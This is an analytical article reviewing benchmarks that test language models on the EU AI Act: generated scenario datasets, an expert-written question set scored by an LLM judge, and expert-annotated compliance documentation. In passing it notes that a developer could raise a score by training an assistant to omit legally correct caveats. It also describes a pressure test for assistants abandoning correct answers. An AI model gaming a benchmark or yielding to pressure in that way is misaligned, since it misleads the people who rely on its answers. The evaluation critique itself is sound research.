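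The dataset also includes a system that filters and ranks applicants for a recruitment agency, similar to the bank's screening tool. The system is correctly labelled high-risk. Its list of related articles has 28 entries but omits Articles 11 and 12, on technical documentation and logs, although the provider must comply with both. A RAG system that correctly retrieved Article 11 would therefore get a lower precision score.

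Davvetas and colleagues checked the scenarios themselves as far as their resources allowed, and they say legal experts or compliance practitioners still need to validate them. They would like a semi-automatic procedure that does not need an expert to supervise everything. They also suggest that legal experts could use the dataset to improve their own classification of AI systems, which seems premature before any expert has checked it.

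### Comparing the rules with the Act

Using Article 10 to define limited risk is a mistake. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026, the article covers only high-risk systems, as did the original version. A system must be high-risk under Article 6 before Article 10 applies to it, so a system covered by Article 10 cannot be limited-risk. Applied correctly, the Article 10 test would add no systems to the limited category, and Article 50 alone would separate limited from minimal risk.

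The labels do not follow Article 50 either. The dataset labels a tool that forecasts foot traffic in shopping centres as limited-risk, although the tool neither talks to people nor generates content. It labels a logo generator as minimal-risk, although Article 50 requires providers of image generators to mark their output as artificial. A RAG system that applied Article 50 correctly would be marked wrong on both, so some of the 70 minimal-risk scenarios counted as misses may have been answered correctly.

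Under the paper's second definition of limited risk, a system operates in or near a critical domain, but either it is unlikely to do significant harm or its provider or users can mitigate the harm. The foot traffic tool fits this definition better, but the Act has no such category, and being near a critical domain has no legal effect. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the specific uses listed in Annex III as exhaustive, so most systems in the annex's eight areas are not high-risk.

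Official guidance also blurs the line between limited and minimal risk. *Risk levels*, a web page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, groups customer service chatbots with spam filters as systems with "no or minimal rules". Neither level is a legal category, so this is not a gap in the law.

#### The formula for market access

The paper also writes the Act's rules as logical formulas. Slightly simplified, one of them reads:

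MarketEligible(s) ↔ HighRisk(s) ∧ MeetsAllObligations(s)

The formula means that a system *s* may go on the market if and only if it is high-risk and meets every obligation. Read literally, this excludes every system that is not high-risk, including spam filters and video games. The paper explains the formula the same way in words, so this is not a typing error. Yet just before the formula, the paper says that the Act largely exempts such products.

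A system should qualify if it does not engage in a banned practice and, where it is high-risk, meets the obligations that apply to it. Leaving aside the transparency duties, that gives:

MarketEligible(s) ↔ ¬Banned(s) ∧ (HighRisk(s) → MeetsItsObligations(s))

The mistake probably did not affect the dataset, since the team generated the scenarios from prompts rather than from the formula. But a compliance checker that used the formula would reject most software.

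#### Influencing voters

Davvetas and colleagues discuss a few scenarios as edge cases. One is a system that manipulates social media content to influence how people vote. They think it looks high-risk but could also be prohibited, because voting could be considered a fundamental right.

The system in the scenario is unambiguously high-risk. Annex III, point 8(b), covers systems meant to influence the result of an election or referendum, or people's voting behaviour. It excludes tools whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as software for campaign logistics, but social media users see this system's output. *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines the system must be "directed towards electoral influence". This excludes a general recommender system that happens to promote political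 posts, but the system in the scenario clearly meets the requirement.

The Act's high-risk category exists largely for systems that threaten fundamental rights but are still allowed under conditions, so such a threat does not by itself make a system prohibited. For example, the European Commission's *Recital 62* page shows that the legislators had the right to vote in mind when they added systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour to this category.

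The paper is still right that Article 5 might apply, though for another reason. Article 5(1)(a) also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Whether the ban applies depends on how the system manipulates content, which is missing from the scenario. If the system shows each voter the true stories most likely to persuade them, "high-risk" is the better answer. If it spreads false reports that polling stations have closed, the ban could well apply, in which case meeting the high-risk requirements would not make the system lawful.

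Most of the ambiguity therefore comes from missing facts, which whoever writes the test item can supply. Some would remain, because no court has decided whether losing the chance to vote, or voting based on false information, counts as significant harm to a person.

#### Barely perceptible prompts

The law is unclear about another edge case, a system that shows "barely perceptible visual prompts to increase subscription upgrades". The Act does not define "subliminal" or specify how faint or brief an image must be. Lawyers could also disagree about whether an unwanted subscription is significant harm. The Commission discusses these concepts in its non-binding guidelines on prohibited practices.

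The authors welcome such cases because they add variety and are interesting for testing retrieval. That makes sense if the scoring allows for doubt, but the classification test accepts only one label per scenario, so a system that gives the other defensible answer loses a point.

### A permitted and a prohibited case for each clause

In the Greek dataset, a system can often recognise a prohibited scenario from its subject. It has to distinguish subliminal advertising from a knitting-pattern app, and the prompt rules out scenarios that qualify for certain exceptions. *Safety Compliance* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, sets a harder task, with lawful and unlawful cases generated from the same clause.

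They first arranged the Act as a tree, with chapters divided into articles, paragraphs and points. Each path from the top of the tree to the end of a branch became a seed, containing one clause and the headings and introductory words above it. For each seed, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one "permitted" and one "prohibited" case. The label was filled into a slot in the prompt, so here too it was set before the case was written. "Prohibited" appears to mean any breach of the Act, not just the practices in Article 5.

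The model had to set out the parties, facts, legal issues, arguments and jurisdiction of each case. The facts could not mention the Act or state whether the system complied with it. This produced 1,684 cases on the Act, which the team split randomly in half for training and testing. They made another 1,012 cases from the GDPR in the same way.

One example uses the clause that lets police search for a suspect with real-time facial recognition in certain serious cases. In DeepSeek's story, the German Federal Police look for a suspected human trafficker at Berlin's central station. A senior judicial authority authorises a 48-hour search, and the police find the suspect and delete everyone else's data.

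This case is evidently meant to be permitted, but its facts do not establish that it is. The same article also requires the police to assess the effect on fundamental rights and, except in urgent cases, to register the system before using it. National law must also allow such searches. None of this is in the story. These conditions are in later paragraphs of Article 5, on other branches of the tree, so the seed did not include them. A clause often depends on the paragraphs beside it as well as the headings above it, so a seed can lack necessary context, although Hu and colleagues describe each one as contextually complete.

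#### Scores close to guessing

Half the cases are permitted and half are prohibited, so guessing would be right about half the time. The six general-purpose models scored between 55.70% and 59.74% on the AI Act cases. DeepSeek-V3.1, which had written the cases, scored 59.03%. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to detect unsafe content such as violence and hate speech, scored 48.34%. There was little reason to expect it to recognise missing technical documentation.

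Hu and colleagues then trained their own model, Compliance Reasoner, starting from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They first trained it to imitate explanations written by DeepSeek, which they had given the verdict in each case and asked why the case was permitted or prohibited. In the next stage, the model produced five answers to each case, and they rewarded it for matching the label and, to a lesser extent, for using the right format.

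The training raised the model's score from 56.41% to 66.86%, the best result on the AI Act cases. On the GDPR cases it reached 77.27%. The model learned to predict DeepSeek's labels. It is harder to tell whether it learned more law, because it could have earned the same reward by using any stylistic difference between DeepSeek's permitted and prohibited cases. Unless the random split kept pairs together, about half the test cases had their counterpart in the training data.

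The average does not show the large differences between chapters. The percentages for each chapter imply that about 320 of the 842 test cases come from Chapter I, which contains the Act's scope and definitions, and only about 67 come from Chapter III, on high-risk systems. It is hard to see how a company could violate a definition, so a test case based on the definition of "risk" can be coherent and still have no legally correct label.

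On the roughly 125 cases from Chapter II, which contains only Article 5, Compliance Reasoner scored 54.40%, which could easily be due to chance. The Greek team's RAG system had an F1 of 0.87 for prohibited scenarios. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast suggests that recognising the subject of a ban is much easier than deciding whether its conditions are met.

Hu and colleagues also had Compliance Reasoner sort existing collections of harmful prompts and responses by chapter of the Act. Most fell under Chapters II and XIII. The researchers say this fits common sense and describe Chapter XIII as penalties, but their own list of chapters puts penalties in Chapter XII. Chapter XIII contains the final provisions, such as amendments to EU regulations on aviation and vehicles, and harmful prompts have no obvious place there.

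Three PhD students in computational linguistics and law checked the quality of the generated data by rating 50 cases from each legal framework. For the AI Act, the average scores were 95.60% for alignment with the law, 98.67% for coherence and 96.53% for relevance to the safety of language models. The paper does not report a blind test in which the students decided from the facts alone whether a case was permitted. Agreement with the labels in such a test would suggest that DeepSeek scored 59% because the cases are difficult, while disagreement would more likely mean that the facts do not determine the answer.

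## Questions with answers written by specialists

A research team can have someone who works with regulation write the questions and the answer key, rather than have a model invent test cases. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes such a benchmark, with 110 open questions about the Act. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold all work for regenold, a German company that sells regulatory services and paid for the research. *AI agents for regulatory use cases* (marco_virgolin, 2026), which advertised the accompanying competition, called the benchmark "independent". None of the named competitors paid for the benchmark, but regenold has a commercial interest in the attention it attracts.

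### From a question to a score

The model gpt-5.4-mini drafted some of the questions from random passages of the Act, and the team corrected or discarded its drafts. One author wrote the annotations and a second reviewed them. Each question has a sample answer, up to five correctness criteria, the articles or annexes a good answer should cite, and an estimate of difficulty. The simplest questions have one criterion. For example, an answer about how the Act defines "risk" must mention the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and should cite Article 3(2).

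An LLM judge, gpt-5.4, receives the question, the answer and the criteria, and passes or fails the answer on each criterion. In early trials, its verdicts matched those of the question's author better when it used the criteria than when it compared answers with the sample answer. While writing a question, the author could get trial answers from several models, see how the judge marked them and reword the criteria.

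Loose correctness is the percentage of all criteria that an assistant's answers pass. Strict correctness is the percentage of questions on which the answer passes every criterion. A program scores the references separately, using two formulas:

- reference correctness = expected references cited ÷ expected references
- reference conciseness = expected references ÷ (expected references + unexpected references cited)

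The program averages both over the questions. Reference correctness has a loose version, which checks only the article or annex, and a strict version, which also checks the paragraph or point.

### Scoring the gas contractor

One of the hard questions concerns a private contractor that runs a region's gas supply for the local government. The contractor licenses an AI system, fine-tunes it on local data and puts it into service under its own brand. It wants to know which parts of the Act to read to classify itself and the system, and whether it must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The answer has to meet four criteria:

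- Article 6 and point 2 of Annex III determine whether the system is high-risk
- Article 25(1) determines whether the contractor has become a provider
- Articles 16 and 26 contain the duties of providers and deployers
- the fundamental rights assessment does not apply to uses under point 2

The contractor needs both sets of duties because it rebrands the system and also uses it. The assistant made by Pharos Labs, an AI company in healthcare, mentioned the provider's duties in Article 16 but left out Article 26, so the judge failed it on that criterion. Its reference list contained three of the six expected entries. If it passed the other three criteria, its scores for this question were:

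| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 3 ÷ 4 | 75% |
| Strict correctness | One criterion failed | 0 |
| Strict reference correctness | 3 ÷ 6 | 50% |
| Reference conciseness | 6 ÷ (6 + 0) | 100% |

The list scored 100% for conciseness because the formula penalises only unnecessary references. An empty list would also have scored 100%, but its reference correctness would have been zero.

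Strict correctness depends heavily on how many criteria a question has. Questions that the author rated hard have 3.7 criteria on average, and easy ones have 1.8. Under strict scoring, assistants failed 31% of the hard questions and 17% of the easy ones, mainly because the hard questions gave them more chances to lose the mark. They failed individual criteria about equally often in both groups, at around 13%.

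### Five specialist assistants against three baselines

Regenold invited about 50 companies, university labs and individuals to submit assistants, and five accepted. These five saw three sample questions but none from the benchmark. The organisers offered them anonymity along with their results. One company and a university lab chose it, and the other three, Pharos Labs, Ansvar AI and Antifragile AI, are named.

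The team compared these five with three baselines that anyone could assemble from commercial products: OpenAI's gpt-5.5 with web search, an unnamed search-based model from early 2025, and gpt-5.5 with a basic RAG setup. The RAG setup fetched five passages from the Act and otherwise mostly used default settings.

Each assistant answered every question in two modes. In easy mode, it received only the question. In hard mode, the question came after a long scripted conversation about the Act. A scripted user then rejected the assistant's answer, saying, "I don't think this is correct. Perhaps your answer contains hallucinations," and asked the question again. Only the second answer counted in this mode.

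The overall score is the geometric mean of eight measures: loose and strict correctness for answers and for references, conciseness for both, tone, and speed. Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three baselines in both modes. The table gives percentages for easy mode, then hard mode. Anonymous 2 is the university lab, which had the lowest overall score.

| Assistant | Strict correctness | Strict reference correctness | Reference conciseness |
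|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 89.1 / 86.4 | 93.9 / 95.4 | 83.4 / 83.4 |
| Ansvar AI | 90.3 / 87.0 | 95.7 / 93.5 | 57.5 / 65.5 |
| gpt-5.5 with RAG | 89.4 / 89.1 | 90.5 / 90.3 | 53.2 / 54.1 |
| Anonymous 2 | 62.7 / 61.8 | 66.0 / 51.3 | 68.2 / 52.7 |

The two winners did not answer more questions correctly than the RAG baseline. Each of the 110 questions is worth 0.9 percentage points, so about one question separated the three in easy mode, and the baseline was two or three questions ahead in hard mode. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

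Pharos Labs won because its answers were shorter and cited fewer unexpected articles. Without the two conciseness measures, the easy-mode overall scores of Pharos Labs, Ansvar AI and the RAG baseline would all be between 94% and 95%. Conciseness matters to a compliance officer who has to look up every citation, and the RAG baseline gave nearly one unexpected reference for each expected one. But Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the unexpected references may have been relevant.

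A company choosing an assistant couldn't have identified the weakest one from its style. The judge approved the tone of 97% of Anonymous 2's easy-mode answers, but more than a third of those answers failed at least one criterion. The lab's assistant was also slow, typically taking more than a minute to answer.

Hard mode was meant to test whether assistants abandon correct answers under pressure, but it had little effect on the leading assistants. The older search-based model's overall score rose by about five points. This is less surprising given that the scripted user never proposes a different answer. The assistant has no wrong belief to agree with, and the message is largely a request to check the answer. A user who insisted that the contractor was only a deployer would be a tougher test.

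### Is "not necessarily" a wrong answer?

Assistants most often failed the question of whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The second most failed question was the same one about a system that detects decision-making patterns or deviations from them. The answer key requires a clear "no" to both and counts "not necessarily" as a fail.

The eight assistants answered each question in both modes, and the judge marked every answer three times, for 48 judgments per question. The judge gave 45 failing marks on the first question and 43 on the second. Since 43 is not a multiple of three, the judge must have marked at least one answer inconsistently.

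#### Removing duplicates

Recital 53 is the best argument for the answer key. It lists turning unstructured data into structured data and detecting duplicate applications as narrow procedural tasks, according to the text on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Such a task is one of the four grounds for exemption under Article 6(3), and the European Commission's draft guidelines require no separate risk assessment once a ground applies. A program that finds two copies of the same CV does not evaluate the applicant, so the exception for profiling would rarely apply. "No" is therefore the right answer for an ordinary deduplication program.

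Under the draft guidelines, a program that structures information by labeling it "useful" or "less useful", or by scoring it, does more than a narrow procedural task. The draft exempts a program that files visa documents and marks exact duplicates, but only if it does not hide documents, rank them by merit or suggest next steps.

The answer also depends on the surrounding system. If the software company sold the bank a separate program that only removed duplicate applications, it would be exempt, but if the company built the same function into its ranking tool, the draft would treat the combination as a single high-risk system. The benchmark question does not specify which case applies, so "normally no", followed by the exceptions, would be a better answer than "no" or "not necessarily" alone.

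#### Detecting unusual decisions

The answer key for the other question is harder to defend because the question leaves out a condition in Article 6(3)(c). Under the text on the European Commission's website, a system does not qualify if its provider intends it to change or influence earlier human decisions without proper human review. A program that automatically reversed a recruiter's unusual rejections would fit the question's description but fail this condition.

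Profiling is also a more serious obstacle here, because a pattern in decisions often reflects how a particular person works. The European Commission's draft guidelines give two examples that fit the benchmark question but lead to opposite answers. The first program analyses officials' past eligibility decisions for quality assurance, without evaluating the officials or proposing outcomes in live cases, and may be exempt. The second looks for deviations from earlier recruitment decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. The draft treats this as profiling, so the program remains high-risk.

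Recital 53 gives the example of a program that checks a teacher's grading for inconsistencies. Since the definition of profiling includes evaluating performance at work, a lawyer could argue that this program profiles the teacher. The legislators evidently thought such a program could be exempt, which supports a narrower reading of profiling, but the Court of Justice has not decided how narrow.

Judging the key by the draft guidelines alone would be unfair. They are not binding, and the European Commission published them on 19 May 2026, after the benchmark's cut-off date of 1 May. They may also have surprised practitioners. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warned that the exemption could be narrower than many providers anticipated. But the profiling exception and the condition about human review have been in Article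 6 since 2024.

In the scripted conversation in hard mode, the assistant tells the user about the profiling exception. If it then answers the benchmark question with a plain "no", it leaves out a condition that it has apparently just explained.

Virgolin and colleagues concede that these failures "may partly reflect the annotator's preference". They assumed users want an unambiguous answer, and they had noticed during annotation that off-the-shelf models tended to hedge. A bare "not necessarily" would be of little use to a company deciding whether to prepare for Articles 9 to 15. A better criterion would require the answer to explain what the classification depends on.

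The two questions hardly affect the ranking, because almost every assistant failed both. They matter more to a developer who uses the benchmark to improve a product, because the easiest way to gain nearly two points in strict correctness is to train the assistant to leave out a legally correct caveat.

Another question contains enough facts for a definite answer, and the key is right to include one. A company uses a powerful language model to estimate whether customers' payment confirmations have arrived by email, and asks whether it must keep logs. Nothing in Annex III resembles this use. The RAG baseline answered that the system would not normally be high-risk "unless it falls within a high-risk category", which restates the rule without applying it.

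### Other doubtful answers in the key

If nearly all the assistants give the same answer and it is marked wrong, the answer key may be mistaken. One question asks about the duties and exceptions for AI systems that interact directly with people, and its answer key lists Article 50(1) and Article 50(4). All 16 answers missed at least one of them. Pharos Labs cited only Article 50(1), which covers such systems. Article 50(4) covers deepfakes and published text, so leaving it out seems correct.

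In another question, the manufacturer of an industrial robot asks whether it must register the robot's AI module in the EU database of high-risk systems. The answer key lists Article 71(1), which sets up the database. Pharos Labs cited Article 49(1), which determines who must register. That citation is at least as useful, but it counts as one missing reference and one unexpected one.

The key also seems to overstate a duty. It requires an answer to say that a provider who learns that its high-risk system presents a risk must investigate the causes and take corrective action immediately. Pharos Labs answered that the provider must take corrective action only if it considers the system non-compliant. This is close to the wording of Article 20, which deals with non-compliance in one paragraph and with risks in the next. The two will often overlap, since a dangerous system may well breach the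 Act's requirements, but the judge failed the answer even though it distinguished them correctly.

Other common failures were genuine mistakes. Asked when a provider may process sensitive data to detect bias, most assistants did not mention that the provider must also comply with data protection law. Most also missed the deployer's duties in the gas question, as Pharos Labs did.

### What agreement with the LLM judge proves

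After the competition, a human reviewer checked 50 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with all of them. The team chose about half from cases in which the judge failed an answer or gave different verdicts on repeated runs, since these were more likely to contain mistakes. In two of the 50 cases, the judge had passed the answer twice and failed it once, and the sample happened to include a "pass" each time. If it had included the "fail" in both cases, agreement would have been 48 out of 50.

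Of the 50 verdicts, 15 concerned tone and 35 concerned correctness. Finding no errors in those 35 is good evidence that the judge is usually reliable, but its error rate on cases like these could still be as high as about 8%. The paper does not say that the reviewer decided each case before seeing the judge's verdict.

The check tested whether the judge applied the criteria properly. The judge's instructions include the line "NEVER question the correctness aspects themselves, just apply them as given". If an answer begins with "not necessarily" and the criterion forbids those words, the judge should fail it, and a careful human reviewer should agree, even if the criterion misstates the law. A judge that applied every criterion correctly would therefore still reproduce every error in the answer key.

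The judge can also give full marks to an answer that meets all the criteria but adds an invented duty, because no criterion mentions that duty. Virgolin and colleagues point this out. They also note that a judge from OpenAI might favour answers written by OpenAI's models, and two of the three baselines are OpenAI models.

To test the answer key, other specialists would have to answer the questions without seeing it. If they also wrote "no" to the question about decision-making patterns, the criterion would be more credible. Disagreement would show that the question lacks facts or that the law is open to interpretation. The second author's review is weaker evidence because someone who reads a plausible answer first may not think of an exception it omits.

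Independent annotation is feasible, at least for simpler labels. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used an LLM judge to classify benchmark questions by the AI capabilities and tendencies they test. To check the judge, a team of experts independently labelled 597 questions, with a 20% overlap to measure how often they agreed before discussing their differences. Regenold's benchmark has no comparable figure for agreement.

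### What multiple-choice questions can detect

*Evaluation of vanilla and RAG-supported LLM comprehension of the EU AI Act* (Tsalera, Pagiatakis and Papadakis, 2026), which Virgolin and colleagues cite as related work, uses a simpler format. It tests language models on 100 multiple-choice questions, with and without retrieval. Comparing the results can show how much a model's answers depend on retrieval rather than on its training. Regenold's competition cannot show this because all three of its baselines could search the web or the Act.

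Multiple-choice questions need no LLM judge, so they avoid errors in grading free text, but their scores include lucky guesses. With four options, a model that can correctly answer 80% of the questions and picks at random on the rest will score about 85%.

Models may also be biased towards certain positions in the list of answers. Żytniewski and Pańkowska (2026) gave seven models questions from the exam for CISA, a certification for information systems auditors. The models averaged 81.8%, and the best two reached 88.4%, but some were biased towards particular options. Shuffling the options and asking again would reveal such a bias. The researchers also warn that exam questions may not capture the complexity of real audits.

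A4Q's *AI Compliance Sample Exam* (2025), a practice test for people, includes a question on which of four practices Article 5 would permit: influencing voters through subliminal stimuli, assessing creditworthiness with documented criteria, real-time biometric surveillance in public spaces, or categorising people by political opinion. The credit assessment is clearly the intended answer.

Yet two of the other practices can fall outside the bans. Article 5 prohibits real-time biometric identification in public only for law enforcement, and that ban has exceptions. It prohibits categorising people by political opinion only if the system infers the opinion from biometric data, so the ban would not cover a program that analysed written posts. A model that can apply these limits and one that merely associates surveillance with illegality will both choose the credit assessment and get the same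 mark.

An open question can reveal the difference. One of regenold's sample questions is whether emotion recognition from biometric data is always prohibited, and a good answer has to include the exceptions without being given them. Open questions also expose omissions, such as the missing Article 26 in the gas question. A multiple-choice version would probably have an option that mentions both providers and deployers, which would point the model to the duties it had left out.

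Multiple choice could suit the question about decision-making patterns better than a criterion that accepts only "no". The options could include "no, provided that people properly review the results and the system does not profile anyone". A model would then get credit for the qualified answer, although it would only have to recognise the exceptions, not recall them.

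## Compliance judgments by legal experts, and how closely models match them

Most of regenold's questions are about what the Act requires, and one author wrote the annotations. Whether a company has met a requirement is harder to judge, and lawyers might easily disagree. For *AIReg-Bench*, Bill Marino, Rosco Hunter and colleagues from the universities of Cambridge, Warwick and Luxembourg had three legally trained people score each test document independently. They published it in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026.

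Such tests attract interest partly because assessing compliance is expensive. Providers of high-risk systems must do it before they sell them, and by some estimates it takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500 per system. A model that gave the same answers as a lawyer would be far cheaper.

### Why the documents are synthetic

Assessors rely heavily on the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. The team found little or no public documentation for real systems, perhaps because companies treat it as confidential, and paying experts to write it would have cost too much.

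Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) also found no example online, so for *Simplifying software compliance* they compiled drafts from IBM Research's documentation of two open-source systems. They checked the drafts against 65 questions based on the Act's documentation requirements. The drafts lacked information for 54% of the questions about a credit approval system and 49% of those about a system that estimates medical spending. IBM hadn't written the material for this purpose, so a company preparing for an assessment should do better.

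Public code repositories are not much more informative. For *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) collected 128 repositories of AI systems, but only ten met their criteria, such as naming an organisation that ran the system. One of their two test systems was a tool that ranks CVs, and its documentation supplied only six of the 44 facts that their software uses to classify a system under the Act.

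Marino and colleagues instead generated documentation with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, in three stages:

1. The model invented AI systems for a given high-risk use, with a provider, a type of algorithm and the people affected.
2. For each system and one article of the Act, it proposed ways in which the system could breach the article.
3. It wrote an excerpt of technical documentation for the system. The team steered two thirds of the excerpts towards a breach and one third towards compliance.

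The eight uses are road traffic safety, gas supply, educational assessment, exam monitoring, recruitment, dismissal, credit scoring and emergency dispatch. Each excerpt covers one of five articles: 9 (risk management), 10 (data), 12 (logs), 14 (human oversight) or 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity). The *AIReg-Bench* repository contains 300 excerpts, and the annotators scored 120 of them.

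The prompts specified subtle breaches and excluded any that consisted of lies or missing details in the documentation. This gives annotators enough facts to judge, but it removes a large part of a real assessor's work. If the company that sells the bank its screening tool never compared age groups, its documentation may not mention age. A model could miss a weakness like this even if it spots those the provider has described.

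### Who scored them

Two of the six annotators were qualified attorneys, three were law graduates and one was a law student. Only two, an attorney and a graduate, specialised in AI regulation. The team explains that few people both know the Act well and are willing to spend many hours annotating.

The annotators attended a training session and were instructed to study the Act for another hour. They were to spend about 20 minutes on each excerpt. They could consult websites and legal commentaries but not language models.

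They scored each excerpt from 1 ("very low probability of compliance") to 5 ("very high probability of compliance") and briefly explained each score in writing. They also scored how plausible the excerpt was as documentation from a large European company. The median plausibility score was 4, and 77% of the scores were 4 or 5. These scores are somewhat reassuring, but the annotators were comparing the excerpts with a kind of document that hardly anyone outside the companies has seen. The team had also interviewed six compliance experts about what such documents contain, and the experts reported that no universal standard exists yet.

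### The traffic system

SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, one of the fictional systems, predicts hazards for a city's traffic managers. Its provider trained it mostly on data from wealthy central districts. Outlying areas have about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system's risk scores for incidents there were 17% lower on average. The provider adjusted the model but could not fully correct the problem, and it added a warning to the operating documentation.

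The three annotators scored SafeRoute's compliance with Article 10 at 2, 3 and 3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it at 3. The same gap in the data came up in all four assessments. The annotator who gave a 2 found the provider's justifications unreasonable but did not give a 1 because the article has "few brightline requirements". Another gave a 3 but thought the warning was insufficient, "hence the AI does not fully comply with the Article".

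SafeRoute's score depends largely on whether a provider may exclude areas for which it has no data from a system's intended purpose, a legal question that none of the annotators addressed directly. Article 10 requires data to be sufficiently representative in view of that purpose, which the documentation limits to the metropolitan core. If this limit is valid, the missing suburbs hardly matter and SafeRoute deserves a high score. The score should be low if the limit is only a disclaimer on a product that will guide traffic across the whole city. One annotator counted the exclusion against the system, and Gemini's assessment was that narrowing the purpose would probably not be enough.

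### Probability of what?

Nobody can check a compliance score against actual outcomes, because no authority has ruled on whether a system like SafeRoute satisfies Article 10. Such a check would be like a weather forecaster counting how often it rained on days with a forecast 80% chance of rain.

The instructions describe the excerpts as material for predicting whether a system will meet the requirements before its final documentation goes to a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. But under Article 43, providers of systems for these eight uses normally assess compliance themselves, without a notified body, so there is normally no certification for a score to predict.

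The SafeRoute scores suggest that the annotators interpreted the scale differently. The 2 partly reflects doubt about what the law requires. The 3 from the annotator who thought the system did not fully comply seems more to measure how much of the article the system satisfied. A lawyer who is certain that a system meets most of Article 10 but breaches one paragraph should give it a 1 for the probability of compliance, but might give it a 4 for the degree of compliance.

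Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", but nothing official yet clarifies what level is appropriate (*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, 2026). Annotators therefore have to choose a threshold before they can say whether a system reaches it.

### How far the annotators agreed

The team measured agreement among the annotators with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

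Alpha is 1 if all raters agree on the score for every excerpt, and about 0 if the scores for an excerpt are no more alike than scores drawn at random from the whole dataset. It works with several raters and missing ratings, and can treat 4 and 5 as closer together than 1 and 5 (Zhao, 2026, *Inter-Annotator Agreement III*).

Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, it can be low even when experts mostly give the same answer. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues asked five AI ethics experts whether 15 facts that their software had extracted were right. The experts said yes in 62 of 72 answers, but alpha was −0.03. With so many yeses, two answers picked at random would match about 76% of the time, and two experts judging the same fact agreed no more often than that. The low alpha means that the few objections were scattered instead of concentrated on particular facts, not that the facts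 were wrong.

*AIReg-Bench* reports an alpha of 0.651 for agreement among its annotators, which it describes as moderate. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the measure, suggested requiring at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

Alpha measures how much annotators disagree, but doesn't identify which of them is mistaken. An annotator who consistently gives lower scores than the others may be applying a stricter standard that could turn out to be right.

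*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) gives an example from medicine. Two physicians reviewed a model's answers to questions about health records. One accepted an answer if its core was right, while the other required complete agreement with the reference. Their agreement was only 0.559 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. An AI judge scored 0.957 against the strict physician and 0.572 against the lenient one. The researchers had chosen the strict criterion in advance, so they could treat the strict physician's verdicts as the relevant ones. For most of the Act's requirements, only the courts currently have the authority to make that choice.

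Agreement may also be lower on the excerpts that matter most, those in which the provider had done something questionable. If the team spread the compliant third evenly across uses, each use has five compliant excerpts, with 15 scores between them. Each use received between 13 and 15 scores of 5, which suggests that annotators recognised most of the compliant excerpts easily and disagreed mainly about the other 80. An alpha for those 80 alone would be more informative.

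### How a median can hide a dispute

The benchmark compares models' scores with the median (middle) of the three annotators' scores. If two annotators give a credit-scoring system 5 for compliance and the third gives it 1, the reference answer for that excerpt is 5.

A model that gives the system 5 has no error, and one that gives it 3, the middle of the scale, is two points off. A model that gives it 1 is four points off, the largest possible error, even though one of the three legally trained annotators also gave it 1. The median would also be 5 if all three annotators had given 5, so a model's error can't be used to tell whether it detected the disagreement.

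In a split like this, the dissenter may have found a breach that the others overlooked, since the prompts asked for subtle ones, and if so the median is wrong. Or all three may have seen the same facts and read the article differently, in which case there may be no correct score yet. The median doesn't show which of these happened, but the written justifications can help to.

The team asked annotators to mark excerpts they found difficult, which could have identified disputed cases, but few did. This is understandable, since two annotators may disagree about whether an excerpt shows a breach and still both find it easy to judge.

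For a bank deciding whether to use the system, the 1 is probably the most useful of the three scores, because it shows that a competent reader might find a serious breach. Replacing the median with the mean would still lose this information, since the mean is 3.67, the same as for scores of 3, 4 and 4. Distinguishing a sharp dispute from mild doubt requires keeping all three scores.

Majority votes can also hide disagreement among experts. When Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues asked their five experts to classify a medical imaging tool, three called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell. The majority answer is "high-risk", but a company would want to know why one expert thought the tool was prohibited.

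### Weighted kappa

Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), two pairs of insurance claims experts gave the same yes-or-no answer on about 91% of judgments, and their kappas were 0.82 and 0.81. Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad. *AIReg-Bench* uses the quadratically weighted version, which squares the gap between two scores, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one:

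κ = 1 − (mean squared gap ÷ mean squared gap expected by chance)

Suppose two models score four excerpts:

| Excerpt | Experts' median | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both models match the median on three of the four excerpts. Model A is off by one point on its remaining excerpt, so its mean squared gap is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. The gap expected by chance is the mean squared gap over all 16 pairings of the four medians with the model's four scores. For Model A this is 4.25, so kappa is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 4.25 = 0.94. Model B rates an almost certain breach as almost certainly compliant, a four-point error, so its mean squared gap is 16 ÷ 4 = 4. Its chance figure is 5, so kappa is 1 − 4 ÷ 5 = 0.20.

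### Ten models from 2025

The team gave ten models the same system descriptions, articles and excerpts as the annotators, with very similar instructions. The models could not look anything up. In the table, the average error is the mean distance, in points, between a model's scores and the annotators' median. The lean is positive if, on average, a model scored systems as more compliant than the median.

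| Model | Weighted kappa | Average error | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | −0.225 |
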